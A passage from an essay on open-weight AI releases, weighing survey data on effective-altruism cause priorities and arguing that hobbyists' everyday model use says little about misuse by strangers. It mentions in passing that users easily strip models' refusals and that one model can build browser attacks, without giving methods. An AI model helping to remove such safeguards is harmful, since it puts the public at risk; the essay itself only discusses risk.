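Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and that 54% of those people had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, highly engaged members wanted such causes to receive 38.9% of the movement's resources, while less engaged members wanted 29.7%. Involvement may make people more concerned about these risks, or those who are already concerned may get more involved.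 None of these surveys included a question about publishing model weights, and a person can fear AI and still favour open release, as Greenblatt tentatively does.

Kahane notes that debunking arguments can succeed against both sides of a dispute. If a critic shows that safety researchers and hobbyists would each have believed what they do regardless of the facts, neither group's confidence is much evidence about the risk of releasing models. Tests of particular models would still be as strong or weak as evidence as they were before.

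### What members learn from running models

Members can reply that they formed their view by using models everyday, with little influence from the forum. This reply is good up to a point, because using a model does show how it behaves. Someone who runs a model at home finds out that it invents sources, loses track of long tasks and does worse than its benchmark scores led her to expect. She also learns how easily people can remove its refusals. A researcher who has read only test results could miss much of this, and hobbyists are often right to correct exaggerated accounts of what a small model can do.

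Her experience is much weaker evidence of what strangers do with the same model. If it has a million users and one in 10,000 commits a serious crime with it, there are 100 such criminals. If she knows 200 other users, there is a 98% chance that none of them is among the 100, and she could honestly report that everybody she has met uses it for code and stories.

Ordinary use also doesn't reveal what a model can do with more time and money. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 to tidy up a spreadsheet won't discover that it can build attacks on Firefox. The model is also far too large to run on a gaming graphics card, so many hobbyists have used only much smaller models. A user without laboratory training can't tell whether the method in a fluent answer about a virus would work.

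Other kinds of first-hand experience are more informative about misuse. People who investigate fraud or respond to break-ins see victims, although they can't always tell which model an attacker used. Some of them probably post on r/LocalLLaMA, since people who work in the industry do. Researchers could survey the subreddit's members to find out whether this group judges open release to be riskier than the others do.
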